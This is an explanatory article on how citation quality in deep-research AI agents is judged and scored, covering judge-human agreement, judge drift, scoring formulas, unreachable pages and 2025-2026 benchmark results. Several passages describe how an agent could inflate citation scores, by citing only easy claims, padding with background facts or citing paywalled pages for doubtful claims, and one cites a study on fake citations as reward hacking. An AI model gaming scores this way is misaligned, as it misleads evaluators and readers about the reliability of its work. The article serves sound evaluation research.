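Judge models' agreement with people varies a lot between studies, even for the same model. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in a set of computer-science research questions called ScholarQA-CS2, with experts who hold advanced degrees. At first, the model and the experts agreed on which report had the better citations only 50% to 63% of the time. The experts had picked their own claims from each report, so they and the model were often judging different sentences.

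In a follow-up study, the experts and the model judged the same claims. Agreement rose to 69% for citation recall (here, the share of claims that their citations fully support) and 75% for citation precision (the share of citations that at least partly support their claim). The model was usually more lenient than the experts. Much of the disagreement involved reports from one product, Elicit. Without those reports, agreement was 75% for recall and 81% for precision.

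In Du and colleagues' test of FACT, the same model agreed with people on more than 90% of the pairs. The two studies measure agreement differently, but the gap probably also reflects the difference in tasks. FACT's judge reads a whole web page. The judge in ScholarQA-CS2 works from excerpts that the agent supplies and has to decide how far they support a scientific claim. A model's good result in one check is therefore weak evidence that it will do well in another.

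Agreement may also depend on how well the experts know the question. In Hwang and colleagues' first comparison, experts agreed with the model on citation recall 53% of the time when judging reports on questions they had written themselves, and 63% of the time when the questions were only close to their field. The researchers suggest that experts who know the literature well expect more from a citation. This is plausible, but with only 60 and 75 comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance.

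A high agreement figure can also come from an easy test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the judge decided whether cited works existed, and its first check against human labels gave 96% agreement on 50 citations. But 88% of those works were real, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. A second check used 150 citations with many more fabrications among them. The judge's accuracy, weighted to match the full set, was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The second result looks worse but is much better evidence that the judge can tell the difference. (One person, the study's author, supplied all the labels.)

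### Cheap and expensive judges

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 claim-citation pairs. The pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. The team had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to the wrong page. Only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported.

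The most expensive of the eight judges cost 49 times as much per verdict as the least expensive, but their confidence intervals on support all overlapped. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 score (0.75), a measure that combines recall with the share of accepted claims that are supported. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.72 at about one twenty-seventh of the cost. An evaluator with a fixed budget would probably learn more by using the cheaper judge and paying people to label some of its verdicts.

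Judges with similar F1 scores can make very different errors, as two of the cheaper ones do. The specificities in the table follow from the published F1 scores and recalls, and the last row applies the formula above.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 82% | 53% |
| Specificity | 86% | 98% |
| Share accepted in this test (18% were supported) | 26% | 12% |
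| Share accepted if 90% were supported | 75% | 48% |

GPT-OSS-120B's strictness does little harm on this heavily damaged report, which has few good citations to reject, but it would halve the agent's score on an ordinary report with mostly good citations. Most of the other judges also made more mistakes on good citations than on damaged ones. The eight judges rejected 86% of even the subtlest false claims, but most also rejected a substantial share of the supported ones.

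The reference labels may contain errors that the labelling models shared. Six models first labelled every pair for relevance and support, and a person then reviewed all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed. A reviewer who saw a unanimous verdict may well have accepted it even when it was wrong. Two of the eight judges were also among the six labelling models, and each came first on one measure, GPT-5-mini on relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 on support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't affect their conclusion about cost, but it may have affected the ranking. On the decisions that the person settled, GPT-5-mini kept its lead but Claude Opus 4.6 fell behind GPT-5.4-mini.

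Leung and colleagues suggest combining several judges to reduce errors. Goo and colleagues reject this because a majority vote among judges with arbitrary cutoffs is still not anchored to human verdicts. Each is partly right, since a vote can remove one model's random mistakes but not a mistake that most of the models share. On relevance, all eight judges were stricter than the reference labels, so their majority would probably have been too strict as well. Part of the problem was the instructions, which mixed relevance with support by asking whether the page provides "supporting information".

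### A judge that changed during the run

A judge that passes its test can still change afterwards. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a language model with web search judged 31,980 citations in one run. Its records did not include the time of each verdict, but the order of the verdicts in the output file showed two sudden changes.

| Part of the run | Citations | Verdicts without any lookup | "Real" | "Fabricated" | "Unverifiable" |
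|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

In the middle part, the judge more often gave a verdict without looking anything up, and it called many more citations fabricated, though the mix of models, subjects and prompts had barely changed. In the last part, the judge went back to looking things up, but the share of "fabricated" verdicts stayed high. The missing lookups therefore can't fully explain the change, and the study doesn't establish the cause.

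The most direct evidence comes from 500 citations that the judge reassessed later with identical prompts. Of the 250 from the first part of the run, the judge labeled 83 fabricated the first time and 111 the second. The number it labeled real barely changed, from 121 to 120. Most of the increase came from 29 citations that it had first labeled unverifiable. The judge had become more likely to label a work fabricated when it couldn't find it.

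A judge that checks support against saved text may be more stable than one that searches the web, because its results don't depend on a search. But a provider can still update the model behind an unchanged name. If the evaluator judges all of one agent's citations before starting on the next agent's, a 12-point shift in the judge's scores would look like a difference between the agents. Judging the citations in random order spreads the shift evenly across the agents. Rejudging a few dozen human-labelled claim-source pairs at intervals would show that the judge had changed.

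### What to publish about the judge

Studies routinely present a judge's raw score without a correction or a confidence interval, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A reader then has no way to tell a careless agent from a strict judge. An evaluator can prevent this by publishing:

- the judge's exact model version, its full instructions and its labels
- how much of each page it read, since Goo and colleagues found that cutting passages short raised the unsupported share severalfold
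- the number of supported and unsupported pairs it accepted and rejected in a test against human labels
- where those test pairs came from, who labelled them, and whether the labellers had seen the judge's verdicts
- the raw score, and the corrected one with its interval if the test pairs came from the same agents
- every verdict with its date and the passage behind it, as far as copyright allows

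*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a judge's test counts, although its judge compared reviewers' comments instead of checking citations. It reports that the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and states the assumption that these rates hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating a confidence interval.

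For the invented check of 1,000 pairs above, the main facts fit in a short note:

The judge read the full saved text of each page, in random order, between 1 and 4 April. Two people who had not seen its verdicts labelled 200 random pairs from the same agent. The judge accepted 162 of the 180 pairs they labelled supported and 4 of the 20 they labelled unsupported. In the main test it accepted 830 of 1,000 pairs. After correcting for the judge's error rates, the estimated share of supported pairs is 90%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 97%.

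## Turning verdicts into scores, and what the scores show

To compare agents, an evaluator has to combine the judge's verdicts into a score. Two evaluators with identical verdicts can still rank the agents differently, because they may count different things or divide by different totals.

### Accuracy, coverage and effective citations

Three scores are common:

citation accuracy = pairs in which the page supports the claim ÷ all pairs checked

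citation coverage = claims with at least one supporting citation ÷ all claims that need a source

effective citations per report = pairs in which the page supports the claim ÷ number of reports

Suppose a report makes 50 claims that need a source. The agent gives 40 of them one link each, and 32 of the linked pages support their claims. Accuracy is 32 ÷ 40 = 80%, coverage is 32 ÷ 50 = 64%, and the report has 32 effective citations.

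Accuracy and coverage come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), which defined them in slightly different forms as citation precision and citation recall. For recall, a sentence counts if its cited pages, taken together, fully support it. The total includes nearly every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", so a check that leaves out common knowledge will usually give the same report a higher score.

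The precision score counts both citations as correct when two pages each support only half of a sentence but together support all of it, as could happen with "Cycling improves heart health (link) and lowers cholesterol (link)". If one page already supports the whole sentence, a second page that supports only half does not count as correct. The judge therefore has to give a verdict on each page and another on all of them together.

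Liu, Zhang and Liang had 34 people judge answers from four AI search engines, collected in February and March 2023. On average, 51.5% of sentences had full support (recall) and 74.5% of citations were correct (precision). The last column of the table combines each engine's two averages using the formula F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Search engine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
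|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 70.6% |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 18.9% |

Publishing only F1 would hide the difference between Bing Chat and Perplexity, whose F1 scores are almost the same. Bing Chat's links usually supported the sentences they were attached to, but about two in five of its sentences lacked full support. Perplexity fully supported more of its sentences, but more than a quarter of its links didn't support the sentences they were attached to.

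### Raising a score without improving the report

An agent can raise its accuracy by citing only easy claims. Suppose the 40 linked claims above consist of 20 simple facts, of which 19 are supported, and 20 difficult comparisons, of which 13 are supported. If the agent deletes the links from the comparisons, its accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, but coverage falls from 64% to 38% and effective citations fall from 32 to 19. The claims are as reliable as before, but the reader has fewer links to check.

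Copying from sources also raises citation accuracy, even when the answer is not much use. When asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Liu, Zhang and Liang found that engines with higher citation precision got lower ratings for usefulness, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weak evidence of a general trade-off, because it compares only four engines' averages and the ratings ranged from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5.

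Counting effective citations creates the opposite incentive, because an agent can gain a citation for each easy background fact it adds. FACT merges repeated facts, but that doesn't prevent this padding, because each added fact can be new.

The score also depends on whether an evaluator averages over reports or pools all their citations. Suppose one report has 5 citations, all good, and another has 95, of which 57 are good. Averaging the two reports' accuracies gives (100% + 60%) ÷ 2 = 80%, which describes a typical report. Pooling the citations gives 62 good ones out of 100, or 62%, which describes a typical citation. DeepResearch Bench averages over reports and counts a report without any citations as 0%.

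### Pages the evaluator couldn't open

Unreachable pages can decide which agent wins. Suppose an evaluator checks 100 citations from each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 60 | 70 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 25 |
| Unreachable | 25 | 5 |
| Accuracy if unreachable counts as failure | 60% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the evaluator drops unreachable pages | 80% (60 ÷ 75) | 73.7% (70 ÷ 95) |
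| Range of possible accuracy | 60% to 85% | 70% to 75% |

B leads by ten points if unreachable pages count as failures, and A leads by about six if the evaluator excludes them. The last row gives a lower bound, which assumes that no unreachable page supports its claim, and an upper bound, which assumes that they all do. B's whole range lies inside A's, so we can't tell from these verdicts which agent is more accurate.

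The evaluator needs to find out how many of the unreachable citations are good. A leads if more than 60% of A's are good, and B leads if fewer than 40% of A's are good. Between those values, the leader depends on B's five unreachable pages. There are only 30 unreachable pages, so a person can try to open them all.

Either way of handling unreachable pages also gives agents a bad incentive. If the evaluator counts them as failures, an agent scores higher by avoiding journals and newspapers that block automated visitors. If the evaluator excludes them, an agent can cite a paywalled page for a doubtful claim without risking a lower score.

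*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search engines and deep-research agents, drops the roughly 15% of sources that Jina's Reader could not fetch, on the grounds that users probably couldn't open them either. But a subscriber or an ordinary browser can open many of these pages, and if users couldn't open them, that would be a reason to count them as failures, since the links would be useless. If 15% of an agent's citations point to unreachable pages and are dropped, a published accuracy of 80% means that the accuracy across all its citations could be anywhere from 68% to 83%.

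*LongSearchEval* keeps access failures separate. An answer group, meaning one item in an answer with all its links, counts as "unverifiable" only if every link failed because of a timeout, a network fault, a bot block or a similar access problem. A group with no links, or with a fabricated address, counts as incorrect. The benchmark then reports three scores:

answer score = correct groups ÷ groups the question asked for

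upper score = (correct + unverifiable groups) ÷ groups the question asked for

answer precision = correct groups ÷ all groups in the answer

The first two scores can't exceed 100%. If a user asks for five hotels and the agent returns six, of which three are correct, two unverifiable and one wrong, the answer score is 60%, the upper score is 100% and the precision is 50%.

The separate label changes a ranking in the published results. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 43.4 to 38.5 on the answer score, but Gemini leads by 50.2 to 48.5 on the upper score. Gemini had the largest share of unverifiable groups among the 16 models.

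The upper score isn't a true upper bound. If a group has two links and only one page opens, the group counts as incorrect when that page lacks some of the evidence, even though the blocked page might contain it. An evaluator could fix this by marking a group "incorrect" only when the pages that opened contradict the answer, or when every page opened and some evidence is still missing.

The safest way to report the result is to count supported, unsupported and unreachable citations separately, with the unreachable ones broken down by fetch outcome. Readers who care about working links can then count dead pages as failures, while those who care whether the agent represents its sources faithfully can treat bot blocks as unknown.

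### Results from 2025

The first widely used scores for deep-research agents are now mainly of historical interest. Du and colleagues collected reports in April and May 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The last column of the table is an estimate from the other two, and it is approximate because the published accuracy is an average over reports.

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per report | Unsupported pairs per report |
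|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7% | 32.5 | about 2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI deep research | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |

Gemini's agent produced by far the most supported claims, but also the most bad citations. A reader who plans to check every link might prefer it, but one who will check only a few would do better with Perplexity's agent. The most accurate system in the table is an ordinary language model with a search tool.

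*DeepTRACE* builds two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows when a statement cites the wrong page even though another page on the agent's list supports it. This requires a verdict for every combination of statement and source, about 80,000 in all, most of them from GPT-5. On 100 hand-labelled combinations, the judge's verdicts correlated at 0.62 with the human labels, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate.

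Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The audit also counts statements that none of the listed sources support, and for Perplexity's agent this share was 97.5%. The agent's citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench was 90.2%, but the two scores have different denominators. An agent can have high accuracy and almost no coverage if it links a few statements correctly and leaves the rest without a source. Still, I would be surprised if a research report's own sources supported only one statement in forty. Failures in extracting the text or the sources could also produce the 97.5% figure, so I would want a sample checked by hand before relying on it.

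*LiveResearchBench*, from October 2025, tested 17 systems and averaged the scores of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It scores citation accuracy separately from citation association, which concerns how a report attaches citations to its claims. The association score depends on how many specific errors the judges find. Longer reports have more places for errors, so an evaluator comparing reports of very different lengths should also report errors per claim.

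### Results from 2026

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark from Perplexity with 100 tasks based on its users' requests. Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got the best score for citation quality, 64.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools got 56.2%, Gemini's agent 51.5%, and OpenAI's agent with the o3 model 45.8%. The judge was Gemini 3 Pro.

The 64.6% is a weighted score on criteria about citations, not the share of citations that support their claims. Each task has a list of criteria, about five of which concern citations. These mostly reward citing primary sources, so an agent could meet one by citing a company's annual report for a figure that the report doesn't contain. The weights include penalties for serious faults. Without weights, Perplexity's agent meets 75.1% of the citation criteria when running on Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.0% on the older Opus 4.5, so the order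 of its two versions depends on the weights.

Perplexity has an obvious conflict of interest, but parts of the design worked against its agent. The requests came from users who seemed unhappy with an earlier answer, and the team sent a task's criteria back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90%.

The scores depended heavily on the judge. The top system scored 50.4% overall with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *DRACO* reports that the ranking was stable across judges, which is true of the first four places. Below them, Claude Opus 4.5 trailed OpenAI's o3 agent with Gemini as the judge and led it with the other two. Replacing Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points and lowered the o3 agent's by about 3, so Sonnet may favour models from its own family.

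*Cited but Not Verified*, from May 2026, comes closer to testing support directly. Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models inside their own agent. A model they don't name judged relevance and support, and they calibrated its support verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Queries with valid citations | Links that work | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
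|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column leaves out queries for which the model produced no valid citations, which helps models that often fail. Pixtral Large comes out ahead of GPT-5.4 although it produced citations for only one query in six. If failed queries counted as 0%, as in DeepResearch Bench, Pixtral Large would drop to about 9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 would drop to about 57%, just below GPT-5.2. (This assumes that support is similar from one query to the next.)

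The most recent results come from *LongSearchEval*, which was published in October 2026 and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. GPT-6.1-Sol has the highest answer score, 68.8, followed by GPT-6-Luna-Pro with 65.9. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −5.7 to 12.0, so either model could be better. GPT-5.4 scores 54.2. Because these scores rate whole answer groups, they don't show what share of a newer model's individual citations are good.

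### Support falls as tool calls rise

Onweller and colleagues also tested whether more searching improves citations. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls and measured the share of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
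| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper summarises this as an average drop of about 42%, meaning percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell by 61.9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 22.1. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 fell by 79% and Claude by 28%, an average of 53%. The links kept working and the pages stayed relevant at every limit, so checking only links and topics would have missed the decline.

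The exact size of the drop is uncertain. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs at each limit, but the percentages suggest small samples. At 50 calls, 98.0% of Claude's links worked and 61.2% of its claims had support. The smallest sample that fits both figures is 49 pairs. With 49 pairs, the 61.2% would have a margin of error of at least 14 points. GPT-5.4's result at 150 calls also fits poorly with its score of 47.7% in the main test, where the closed models made between 73 and 211 tool calls.

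Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, where a model confuses its sources when it has too many. That is plausible, but the claims probably changed too. An agent with two tool calls can report only what it finds on the first pages, and such claims are easy to support. With 150 calls, it can attempt detailed comparisons that need several sources, and a check that judges each page alone will often reject these comparisons.

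More searching could give the reader more supported claims while accuracy falls. If a report had 10 pairs at the lowest limit and 60 at the highest, then at GPT-5.4's rates the supported pairs would rise from about 8 to 10 and the unsupported ones from about 2 to 50. To test whether accuracy falls because of overload or because the claims are harder, an evaluator could give the agent a fixed list of claims to source and vary only how many other pages it reads.

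### Comparing results from different benchmarks

Perplexity's agent scored 90% in DeepResearch Bench in 2025 and 65% in DRACO in 2026. The first number is the share of supported pairs and the second is a weighted score for meeting criteria, so the drop doesn't show that its citations got worse. Gemini's scores of 81% in DeepResearch Bench and 48.5% in *Cited but Not Verified* can't be compared directly either, even though the second test took some of its questions from the first. DeepResearch Bench tested Google's finished product, while *Cited but Not Verified* tested a newer model inside an outside team's agent, and the two used different extractors and judges.

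| Test | What the score counts | Judge | What the researchers ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | A claim and one page | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Companies' products and models with search |
| *DeepTRACE* | A statement and one source | GPT-5 | Companies' products |
| *DRACO* | A criterion for the report | Gemini 3 Pro | Companies' agents and models with search |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | A sentence and one page | Not named | Models inside the researchers' agent |
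| *LongSearchEval* | An answer with all its links | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Models inside the researchers' agent |

To measure progress between 2025 and 2026, an evaluator would need to run old and new reports through the same extractor and judge, using page text saved when each agent ran. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because the method is the same for every system, but they can still favour an agent whose sources are easier to download.

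Despite these differences, several tests found that a working link is a poor guide to whether a source supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, nearly all the closed models' links worked, but none of these models had support for more than 77% of its claims. OpenBioRQ likewise found that more biomedical citations pointed to real sources than supported their claims.

Ranking systems by accuracy and by quantity also tends to put different ones first. In 2023, Bing Chat had the highest precision and Perplexity the highest recall. In 2025, Perplexity's agent was the most accurate of the four deep-research agents, while Gemini's had more than three times as many effective citations. Grok's agent had the fewest effective citations of the four and was still less accurate than Perplexity's, so these results don't establish that citing more makes an agent less accurate.
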